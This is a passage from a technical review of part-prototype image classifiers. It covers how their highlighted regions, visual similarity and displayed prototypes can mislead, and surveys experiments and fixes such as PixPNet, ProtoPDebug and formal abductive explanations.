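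*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* objects that this assumption ignores how the network is built. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity, wherever it occurs in the latent grid. Swapping the grid's rows and columns would therefore leave every score and prediction unchanged, but it would move a box from the top right corner to the bottom left. Ordinary convolutional networks don't rearrange their grids this way. Their more serious problem is that a latent patch can depend on far more pixels than the box contains.

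### The receptive field

The receptive field of a latent patch is the area of the photograph whose pixels can influence it. Each layer of a convolutional network computes a value from a small window of the layer below, typically 3 by 3. A value in the first layer therefore depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and a value in the second on 5 by 5. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, make the field grow faster. If $r$ is the width of the field and $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring grid positions, a layer with window width $k$ and step $s$ changes them as follows:

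$$r \leftarrow r + (k-1)\,j \qquad\qquad j \leftarrow s\,j$$

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with $k$ = 3 and $s$ = 1, and five pooling layers with $k$ = $s$ = 2. Starting from $r$ = $j$ = 1, these layers give a grid spacing of 32 pixels but a receptive field 212 pixels wide. The patch in the middle of the grid can depend on 90 percent of the photograph, while a corner patch can depend on 30 percent because much of its receptive field lies outside the picture. The average over the grid is 52.5 percent. For most of the deeper backbones in earlier part-prototype networks, the average is 100 percent.

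These figures are upper limits, because a pixel inside the field may have almost no effect on the score. Only experiments can show how much the area outside the box matters.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, designed such an experiment. For each test photograph in the CUB bird dataset, they follow three steps:

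1. Find the prototype with the highest activation and box the brightest 10 percent of its stretched map.
2. Leave the pixels inside the box alone and alter those outside it in 40 small steps, using gradients to make that prototype's activation as low as possible.
3. Run the network on the altered photograph and compare the results.

If the score depended only on the boxed pixels, nothing about the match would change. Sacha and colleagues measure the change in four ways. Location change is 1 minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover. Activation change is the percentage by which the activation falls. Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other species that now score higher than the original one. The fourth measure is the loss of accuracy.

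They tested four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone, with and without a training method meant to compensate for the problem:

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy, original photographs (%) | Accuracy, altered photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, compensated | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
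| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, compensated | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, compensated | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, compensated | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

Changing pixels outside the box could thus reduce ProtoPNet's highest activation by almost a quarter. A location change of 24 percent would result if every box slid sideways by about a seventh of its width, though the average could also come from a few boxes that moved far.

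Activation changes are hard to compare across networks because the similarity formulas differ. If the squared distance between a patch and a prototype rises from 0.02 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity falls by 17 percent, but ProtoTree's similarity, $e^{-d^2}$, falls by only 2 percent. ProtoTree's low figure of 6.5 is therefore not evidence that it is reliable, and it loses the most accuracy of the four networks. Removing TesNet's special loss terms made little difference, so they don't explain its good results. Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function does.

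The size of the receptive field seems to matter. With a VGG-16 backbone, which has a smaller field, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0 percent and its rank change 1.2. But changes outside the box still reduced accuracy from 71.0 to 64.9 percent.

These alterations are designed to mislead the network, like the faint noise that Hoffmann and colleagues used to move a match. They show that pixels outside the box can change the score, but not that those pixels supplied a quarter of it in the original photograph.

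The compensation has two parts. The first is an extra loss term. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's bright region blacked out, and the loss term penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This adds about 40 percent to the training time. The second part is covering random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise, which adds almost no time.

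For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the activation change from 23.7 to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy on the original photographs to 78.6 percent. The loss term alone, at its highest weight, reduced the activation change to 2.9 percent, but accuracy on altered photographs was 66.5 percent, lower than without any compensation. TesNet did best with only the rectangles. ProtoPool hardly improved with either the rectangles or the loss term, perhaps because its focal similarity depends on every grid position by design.

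Compensation is therefore well worth using, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will depend less on the area outside the box. A network trained on photographs with noisy rectangles may instead have learned to resist disturbances in general.

### Tracing the score back to its pixels

Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and improve the map. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods that trace the highest similarity in the grid back through the backbone to the pixels. SmoothGrads calculates how sensitive the similarity is to each pixel, averages the result over ten noisy copies of the photograph and multiplies it by the pixel values. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which Gautam and colleagues developed for ProtoPNet, divides the similarity among the values in the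 layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels.

To find out which map is most faithful, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacken the pixels that a map ranks highest and recompute the similarity at the same grid position. They do this for areas of up to 2 percent of the photograph and average the share of the similarity that remains. A value near 1 means that the marked pixels hardly mattered. The results for test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone, were:

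| Network | Photographs | Stretched map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree | Whole bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the stretched map is barely better than choosing pixels at random. One grid square covers about two percent of the photograph, so blacking out nearly the whole square beneath the best match hardly changes the score. The differences are smaller for ProtoPNet on cropped birds, where the bird fills most of the picture and even a misplaced box will probably overlap the bird.

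An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), illustrates the contrast with a single match. Deleting the pixels that the stretched map ranked highest had little or no effect on the similarity. Deleting the 1 percent of the photograph that SmoothGrads ranked highest reduced the similarity to 2 percent of its original value, and deleting half as many pixels using PRP's ranking had the same effect.

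The deletion test also shows that the area that strongly affects the similarity score can be much smaller than the receptive field. Deleting less than 2 percent of the photograph, with the pixels selected using PRP, reduced the average similarity to ProtoPNet's prototypes to below a fifth of its original value. The same drop required deleting about 7 percent for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone. These pixels are necessary for the match, but the test doesn't show that they would be enough without the rest of the photograph.

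A misplaced box can make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5 percent of its marked area overlapped the bird. By this standard, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes counted as background with the stretched maps, but only 0.5 percent, a single prototype, did with PRP. Some background prototypes are probably real, since ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone had 15.4 percent with the stretched maps and still had 10.0 percent with PRP. A developer who removes background prototypes based only on stretched maps may therefore delete good ones.

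The new maps vary in reliability. SmoothGrads put 8.7 percent of the same ProtoTree's prototypes on the background, while PRP put 0.5 percent there. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* includes a different test, which starts with random noise and restores the photograph's pixels in the order a map ranks them. On one ResNet-50 network, PRP did worse than the stretched map, recovering the full similarity only after all the pixels had been restored.

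### Limiting the receptive field

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* changes the network so that the box marks the region the score was computed from. Its network, PixPNet, takes features from an intermediate layer of the backbone, before the receptive field has grown too large. An algorithm calculates the exact receptive field of every latent patch, and the explanation marks that field instead of a stretched grid square. In the heat map, each pixel gets the highest similarity of any patch whose receptive field contains it.

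A field that is too small may contain too little information to identify a bird, so the paper looks for a compromise. It first compares intermediate layers of several backbones on ten classes from ImageNet, then trains PixPNets on whole bird photographs. The last two columns give the share of pixels that the restoration test needs to recover the original similarity:

| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field (%) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map (%) | Pixels needed, stretched map (%) |
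|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100 | 81.8 | – | – |

The last two columns compare maps of the same network, so the gain comes entirely from drawing the field correctly. For VGG-13, drawing it correctly also raised the share of prototypes that consistently mark the same body part from 48.1 to 66.9 percent.

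The paper claims that PixPNet does not sacrifice accuracy, but its most accurate version has a receptive field of 100 percent and so provides no localisation. The version with the smallest field in the table is 6.5 points less accurate. That is still about as accurate as the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues tested on whole photographs, but the comparison favours PixPNet because it also uses cosine similarity. However, PixPNet's developers chose their settings on separate validation data, while they found that the released code for ProtoPNet and its successors uses test accuracy to guide training, which may have inflated the older results.

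### A better drawing or a different network

Redrawing the highlighted region does not reduce accuracy and works on networks already in use, but it relies on post-hoc methods such as SmoothGrads and PRP, and part of ProtoPNet's appeal was that it did not need them. If one method places a prototype on the bird and the other places it on a branch, the user needs a further test to choose between them, and the answer may depend on the backbone.

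If the network has a limited receptive field, the user can be certain that no pixel outside the marked area contributed to the similarity. In the VGG-13 version, though, that area can be as large as 76 by 76 pixels, about five times the area of a stretched grid square. The drawing does not show which pixels inside it mattered, so the user cannot tell whether the similarity came from the red crown or from something else in the square.

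For a new system in which highlighting the wrong region could cause harm, a limited receptive field is the better choice if the task can tolerate the lower accuracy. PRP could then rank the pixels inside that field, where a mistake would do less damage. For an existing network, a traced map reported with its deletion score is clearly better than the stretched map.

### Transformers

Because the tokens of a vision transformer exchange information, the receptive field is the whole image from the first attention layer onwards.

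*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports good results for ProtoViT on the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues. The activation fell by 2.9 percent, and accuracy dropped from 85.4 to 82.8 percent. The location change was 21.7 percent, better than ProtoPNet's but worse than TesNet's. Ma and colleagues conclude that ProtoViT is about as reliable as convolutional designs, but concede that some misalignment remains.

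A harsher test gives a much worse picture. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, pass each region that an explanation marks through the transformer without any of the other image tokens. If the region's own pixels supplied the evidence, accuracy should hardly change. They also replace a region's pixels with the average colour and measure how much of its evidence remains. The table gives results on birds for ProtoPNet, ProtoViT, two other part-based transformers, and their own IsoPartFormer:

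| Network | Normal accuracy (%) | Regions isolated (%) | Isolated and retrained (%) | Evidence left after removing the region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 | 5.9 |

The second accuracy column probably exaggerates the problem, because these networks were not trained on isolated regions. Retraining makes the comparison fairer, and it nearly closes the gap for PDiscoFormer but not for the three prototype networks. ProtoViT's very small regions also reduce its accuracy in isolation. With the larger parts that IsoPartFormer uses, ProtoViT's accuracy in isolation was 44.8 percent.

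Tomczyk and colleagues conclude from the last column that most of the evidence leaks in from the rest of the image. But some of ProtoViT's evidence may be a baseline similarity that almost any bird photograph would get. Deleting everything except the marked region changes its evidence by only 9.8 percent, so the evidence stays high whichever part of the photograph is missing. Under either explanation, readers can learn little about the marked pixels from the score. The contributions ProtoViT reports for its regions had a correlation of only 0.11 with the actual effects of removing those regions, compared with 0.94 for IsoPartFormer.

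IsoPartFormer applies PixPNet's principle to transformers. It divides the bird into six parts and encodes each from its own patches alone. Some evidence lies in combinations, such as a head and wing that are ambiguous separately, so it adds a term for each of the 15 pairs, computed only from the two parts involved. The class score is the exact sum of these terms. On birds, aircraft and cars, isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same model using full attention. The high accuracy in the table is partly due to a very large backbone, but a version with a backbone the same size as PDiscoFormer's still reached 90.7 percent.

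A separate step outlines the six parts by grouping the patches of the whole bird, and each part's weight is the share of the bird it covers. Pixels outside a part can therefore still affect its outline and weight.

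## Whether patches the network finds similar look similar to people

Even when the marked pixels did produce the score, "this looks like that" implies that the two parts look alike. But the score measures closeness in latent space, so the display assumes that two patches are similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues state this assumption and argue that explanations by comparison need it. Pointing to two similar things can justify a judgement because the listener sees the similarity too. If the network scores two patches as similar for some other reason, the reader would have to make sense of the latent numbers.

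The assumption can fail in two ways. Two patches may be close in latent space, and so get a high similarity score, but look nothing alike. Patches that look the same may also be far apart in latent space, which would mean the score depends on something the pictures don't show. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the first possibility with faint noise and the second with image compression.

### Close in latent space, different to the eye

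They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird dataset with Chen and colleagues' settings, using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. For each test, they chose a photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A program then searched for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels of the photograph $x$ that would move the match:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{l \in T} s_l(x+\delta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{l \in H} s_l(x+\delta) \qquad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

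Here $s_l$ is the prototype's similarity at grid position $l$, $H$ is the set of positions on the head where the prototype matched, and $T$ is the set of target positions, for example on the stomach. Each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range. The search took 40 small steps.

People can't see changes of this size, but in one example they raised the head prototype's similarity to the bird's stomach above its original similarity to the head. The network still identified the species correctly, but Hoffmann and colleagues considered only photographs that it classified correctly both before and after the change. A head prototype that matches a stomach can also add just as much to its species' score, because the score doesn't depend on where in the photograph the match is.

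To find out how often such a change is possible, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move the matches of each photograph's five highest-scoring prototypes. At least one match moved in 99.5 percent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0 percent with ResNet-34. A match counted as moved if the prototype became more similar to any other grid position, even an adjacent one, than to the original, so the share of photographs with an absurd match is probably lower.

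As a countermeasure, they tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from photographs that already contain noise designed to mislead it. This cut the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with ResNet-34, which is far too much for most uses.

Similar noise can make almost any deep network misclassify an image, and ProtoPNet inherits this weakness from its backbone. The experiment proves that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but it doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs in unaltered photographs. Schlinge and colleagues' evaluation includes a measure of how consistently a prototype marks the same body part, but this is only indirect evidence of resemblance, since two birds' heads may look nothing alike.

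### Alike to the eye, far apart in latent space

JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed those species' training photographs to 20 percent quality, and trained new ProtoPNets. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if their pictures come from different sources.

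They then took compressed test photographs that the networks classified correctly, noted the highest-scoring prototype for each, and gave the networks the uncompressed originals. In the published examples, that prototype's similarity score fell sharply, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. The few prototypes that scored highest on the compressed version were also generally not the highest on the original, so a user would see a different explanation for what looks like the same picture.

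The accuracy figures show how much the networks relied on compression:

| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training: test photographs compressed the same way (%) | Same networks: test photographs uncompressed (%) | Random compression in training: test photographs uncompressed (%) | Ordinary training: test photographs uncompressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
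| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in the first two tests, so the whole drop comes from the species whose pictures the researchers had compressed. An overall drop of 31 to 36 points means accuracy on those species fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had largely learned to recognise them by their compression traces, and a user looking at two matching wings would not have known this.

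A plain network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same shortcut, but ProtoPNet is supposed to show what it relies on. Its scores correctly reflected the traces, but people couldn't see them in the pictures it displayed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those in MRI and ultrasound images, have similar effects. They consider this more serious than the failure on birds because people are poor at noticing nonsensical matches between medical images.

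The remedy for compression reduces accuracy much less than the one for adversarial noise. During training, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every photograph a 50 percent chance of being compressed, regardless of species, so that compression traces no longer indicated the class. The similarities became much steadier, but not completely steady. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose by 0.6 points with ResNet-18, fell by 1.9 with ResNet-34 and hardly changed with VGG-19, although the researchers describe their countermeasures as reducing accuracy. However, developers have to suspect compression before they can apply this remedy.

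### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether projection onto real photographs guards against meaningless prototypes. They trained the transformer-based network ProtoViT to recognise birds. For each prototype, they then searched photographs of cars for the most similar group of latent patches, replaced the prototype with that group, and refitted the last layer.

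They did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that don't occur in the bird dataset. The accuracies on bird photographs are averages of five runs:

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes (%) | Prototypes from other bird species (%) | Car prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, replacing every bird part with a car part lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the cars did as well as the unfamiliar birds. Ma and colleagues reported 85.8 percent for the same design with its normal prototypes, so nobody could have spotted the substitution from the accuracy alone. With the smallest backbone, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The search through all the cars mattered. In a simpler version, Baniecki and Biecek assigned the cars to bird species at random and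 let projection choose only among those assigned to each prototype's species, which gave CaiT an accuracy of 74.5 percent.

A classifier can identify bird species using prototypes of car parts because a prototype only has to be a useful reference point. Similarities to many car parts can locate a bird in latent space, just as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map, even one far from all of them. The last layer can then learn which combinations of similarities go with which species.

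Some of the matches are obviously based on colour, such as black wings with black car doors. In another, the network matched a bird's eye with a headlight and gave the pair a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into such pairs. A person who looks for a shared feature will usually find one, and the same confirmation bias applies when both pictures show birds.

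The car experiment shows that projection doesn't ensure resemblance. Projection returns the nearest patch in a collection, however poor a match it is. Theorem 2.1 doesn't ensure resemblance either, because it covers only predictions. When ordinary prototypes look like the parts they match, it is because of the training losses and the rule that projection must choose from photographs of the right species.

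The car prototypes don't show that ordinary training produces prototypes like these, because someone with full access to the network had to put them there. A user who saw the whole source photographs would notice the cars at once, but might not if shown only small crops. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That goes too far, because the evidence shows that accuracy is no sign of meaningful prototypes, not that prototypes are generally meaningless. Baniecki and Biecek also found that a prototype network's explanations could fail to reveal behaviour that someone had deliberately planted in it.

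### Whether a 1 can look like a 0

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) reports a related problem with handwritten digits. García-Cuesta and colleagues extended Li and colleagues' decoder-based design by stacking several prototype layers. One of their networks had to tell the digit 0 from all other digits. They copied the four prototypes from its last layer into a simpler network with a single prototype layer, kept them fixed, and trained the rest. The simpler network was 99.83 percent accurate.

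The decoder draws the fourth prototype as a clear 0, but when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66 percent went to "others". They call it a possible decoy, a convincing picture of one class that supports the other. A user who saw only the picture would wrongly take the prototype as evidence for 0.

In this case, however, latent and visible similarity agree. The twelve test images closest to the prototype are all well-formed zeros, and the network classifies all of them correctly. The prototype's weight is misleading. Weights multiply distances, as in Li and colleagues' network, so this prototype raises the score for "0" relative to "others" as an image gets further from it, and the other prototypes have to compensate. The prototype also favours one class only slightly. A split of 66 to 34 scores about 0.08 on the measure of decisiveness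 that García-Cuesta and colleagues propose, which runs from 0 to 1.

Printing the weights shows the reversal, as it did for the misleading 2 in Li and colleagues' network. ProtoPNet makes such a reversal less likely because each prototype starts with a positive weight for its own species.

A side result from García-Cuesta and colleagues is more relevant to the cars. In an experiment with all ten digits, they replaced the learned prototypes with random numbers and kept those fixed while the rest of the network trained. Accuracy was about the same, and the decoder still drew sharp digits. Training had evidently fitted the encoder and decoder to the random prototypes. So neither high accuracy nor a clear picture shows that training selected a prototype for its meaning.

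These results all come from one easy dataset of digits. One reviewer of García-Cuesta and colleagues' paper objected, in the journal's review record, that findings on the digits may not transfer and that the paper's claim of a "structural paradox" lacked support without broader tests. The published version still uses only the digits.

### Finding out what a match depends on

One reply to these problems accepts that pictures alone are ambiguous and adds words. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta and colleagues alter a photograph in five ways and measure how much each alteration lowers a prototype's similarity:

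- they shift the hues, so that a blue bird becomes purple;
- they blend the photograph with a grey version of itself, which lowers the saturation;
- they blend it with a uniform grey, which lowers the contrast;
- they displace the pixels along waves, which distorts shapes;
- they smooth away fine detail, which weakens texture.

If $g$ is the similarity between the prototype and the original photograph, and $\hat g_i$ is the similarity at the same grid position after alteration $i$, the importance of that characteristic is

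$$\phi_i = g - \hat g_i$$

Suppose a match scores 4.0 before any alteration, 2.5 after the hue shift and 3.9 after the distortion. The drops give hue an importance of 1.5 and shape 0.1, so the match depends more on colour than on shape. Nauta and colleagues made the five importance scores comparable by tuning the alterations until each moved the training photographs by the same average distance in latent space.

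To describe a prototype in general, they average its importance scores over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its similarity to the prototype:

$$\Phi_i = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{i,k}\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights keep photographs that lack the part from diluting the result. If a second photograph has a similarity of only 0.5 and a hue importance of 0.1, the plain average of the two hue importances is 0.80, but the weighted average is 1.34.

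They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone, 2,000 prototypes and an accuracy of 78.3 percent. Hue, shape and texture mattered greatly for some prototypes and little for others, while contrast and saturation had modest effects throughout. Some results contradict what the crops suggest. One prototype shows webbed red feet, but hue counted for much more than shape, and the best matches from other species also had red feet. Another seems to show a red eye but matched birds with black eyes, because it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye. A green, dotted patch from a spotted catbird matched a bird of a different colour because of texture, contrast and shape.

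These examples are better evidence that ordinary matches can mislead than the stomach or the cars, because nobody had added noise to the photographs or swapped the prototypes. But Nauta and colleagues selected the examples and don't say how common such cases are.

Prototypes that look alike can also depend on different visual features. In the same network, four white pelican prototypes came from crops that look much the same, but one relied mainly on shape and contrast, another on texture and two on hue. Most near-duplicates, however, were redundant. Of the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 were very close in latent space. Most of the close pairs had similar importance scores.

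The method runs the network on altered photographs, so it measures real changes in the score. It is still a post-hoc method, though. The five characteristics also aren't fully separate, since smoothing away texture softens outlines too. No independent record exists of what a prototype encodes, so Nauta and colleagues checked their explanations by looking at high-scoring photographs and by comparing importance scores from training and test data. They report no significant difference between the two sets, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a difference.

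The five alterations don't include compression. Nauta and colleagues note that others can easily add more, and a test with JPEG compression would presumably have exposed the shortcut in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks. But both this test and training on compressed photographs require someone to think of compression first.

### Changing the similarity itself

Another approach is to train the network to match human judgments of similarity. PIP-Net does this in part by learning to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of a photograph. This addresses the second direction of the assumption, that patches which look alike are close in latent space. It does little for the first, that patches close in latent space look alike, because the comparison doesn't train the network to place different-looking parts far apart.

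A result from Baniecki and Biecek suggests that this gap matters. They trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then tested them on photographs of birds. The networks classified about 65 percent of the birds as the kind of image they were trained on, and they never abstained, although PIP-Net is designed to be able to. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results in the original PIP-Net paper.

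A person can also judge the prototypes directly. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced, works in rounds:

1. The program shows the user each prototype, together with the training photographs that activate it most.
2. If the match depends on something irrelevant, the user marks it as forbidden, either for one class or for all. The user can also mark good prototypes as worth keeping.
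3. The program cuts out the marked region and computes its latent features.
4. It retrains the network with two extra loss terms, and the next round begins. The process ends when the user finds nothing more to forbid.

Their example is a blue square that appears in every training photograph of the crested auklet, a seabird. The network learns the square instead of the bird and mistakes other birds with a blue square for auklets. The extra loss terms are

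$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y} \max_{p,\,f}\, s(p,f) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{keep}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y} \min_{p,\,g}\, s(p,g)$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $p$ runs over the prototypes of class $y$, $f$ over its forbidden cut-outs and $g$ over the good ones. With ProtoPNet's similarity, a prototype at a squared distance of 0.02 from a forbidden cut-out adds 3.93 to the sum for its class. Moving it to a squared distance of 0.30 reduces this to 1.47. The penalty stays in place during later training, so the network can't easily learn the blue square again.

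Earlier methods required people to mark the irrelevant pixels photograph by photograph. With ProtoPDebug, a person can judge a blue square once, and that judgment applies to every photograph that contains it. Bontempelli and colleagues report that ProtoPDebug outperformed the existing methods with a fraction of the annotation.

The correction isn't always complete. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* compares correction methods using one user's feedback on a network whose training data contained unwanted patches. After ProtoPDebug, 21 prototypes (6.3 percent) still showed mainly those patches. The paper's own method, Proto-RSet, left seven, all of which the user had failed to mark. The difference is only suggestive because there was one user, but the seven missed prototypes show that feedback is limited by what people notice.

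That limit is more serious for faults that people can't see. Nobody would have forbidden the compressed wings in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, because they look like normal wings. ProtoPDebug also takes its cut-outs from the stretched similarity map, so if the map marks the wrong place, the program may forbid the features of a patch that wasn't at fault.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that stand for two things at once, such as a beak and a foot. Its method collects the patches that strongly activate a prototype and links every pair whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. It then looks for two separate groups of linked patches, and starts by splitting the prototypes whose groups are furthest apart. But it measures that separation in latent space too, so if the backbone gives beaks and feet nearly the same features, they will form a single group, and only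 a person looking at the patches could tell that the prototype mixes them.

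## Whether the prototypes shown are enough to fix the decision

A part-prototype network can mark the right region and match parts that look alike, but its explanation can still be insufficient to determine the decision because it shows only a few of the similarity scores.

### The penguin example

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, which they name only to make the example easy to follow. The table gives each prototype's weights and its activations for two photographs:

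| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, photograph A | Activation, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal penguin's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal penguin's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the emperor scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal penguin scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network classifies the bird as a royal penguin. A display limited to the most active prototype would show the royal penguin's beak, with an activation of 8.

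Photograph B has the same top prototype with the same activation, but its emperor prototypes are much more active, so the emperor class wins by 137 to 115. The network gives the two photographs different labels even though "It has a royal penguin's beak" is equally true of both.

The explanation of photograph A is faithful but incomplete. The beak did contribute 80 of the 115 points, but the explanation leaves out the other 35, just as quoting one fuzzy rule leaves out the other rules that add up to the decision.

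### Testing a list by its worst case

Photograph B proves that the beak alone does not fix the decision, but looking for such counterexamples one at a time could never prove that a longer list of prototypes does. Soria and colleagues instead bound the activations of the prototypes missing from the list. If the list contains the most active prototypes in order, no unlisted prototype has a higher activation than the lowest one listed. ProtoPNet's similarity is also never negative, so each unlisted activation lies between zero and that lowest listed activation. For each unlisted prototype, the test uses whichever of these two values is worse for the predicted class.

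Let $a_1$ to $a_5$ be the activations in the order of the table. The royal penguin's lead over the emperor is

$$-10a_1 - 10a_2 - 2a_3 + 10a_4 + 15a_5$$

Suppose the list contains only the royal penguin's beak, so $a_4$ = 8 and the other activations can be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 8 and the crest activations are 0. Its lead is then −80 − 80 − 16 + 80 + 0 = −96, so the emperor could win by 96 points.

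The next most active prototype in photograph A is the emperor's neck patch, at 3. Adding it to the list lowers the cap on the activation of the remaining three prototypes from 8 to 3. In the worst case, the royal penguin now leads by −30 − 30 − 6 + 80 + 0 = 14 points, so these two prototypes are enough to fix the decision.

The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but it is listed mainly because it lowers the cap on unlisted activations. A display with the two pictures and the numbers 8 and 3 would therefore be sufficient only for a reader who knows that nothing else scored above 3. For any other reader, an unlisted activation could be as high as 9.21, ProtoPNet's maximum, so the list would also have to include the emperor's beak.

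The guarantee covers images with exactly the listed activations. Few other images will have a beak activation of exactly 8, but the 14 spare points allow some variation. If the other values stay the same, the royal penguin still wins in the worst case with any beak activation above 6.6.

With more than two classes, the predicted class $c$ has to pass the test against every rival $k$. Its worst-case lead is

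$$m_k = \sum_j (w_{cj} - w_{kj})\, a_j^*$$

Here $a_j^*$ is the actual activation of prototype $j$ if that prototype is on the list. If it is not, $a_j^*$ is the cap when the prototype has a higher weight for the rival than for the predicted class, and zero when it has a higher weight for the predicted class. The list is sufficient if $m_k$ is positive for every rival $k$. On the bird dataset, this condition must hold for 199 rivals, and a single close rival can make the list much longer.

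### Abductive latent explanations

Soria and colleagues borrow the idea of a guaranteed explanation from formal explainable AI, a field that tries to prove statements about a model's decisions. An abductive explanation of an image is a set of its pixels such that any image with the same values at those pixels gets the same label. Proving this for a neural network requires an automated solver, and the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. The explanation is also hard to use, because a scattered set of pixels means little to a person.

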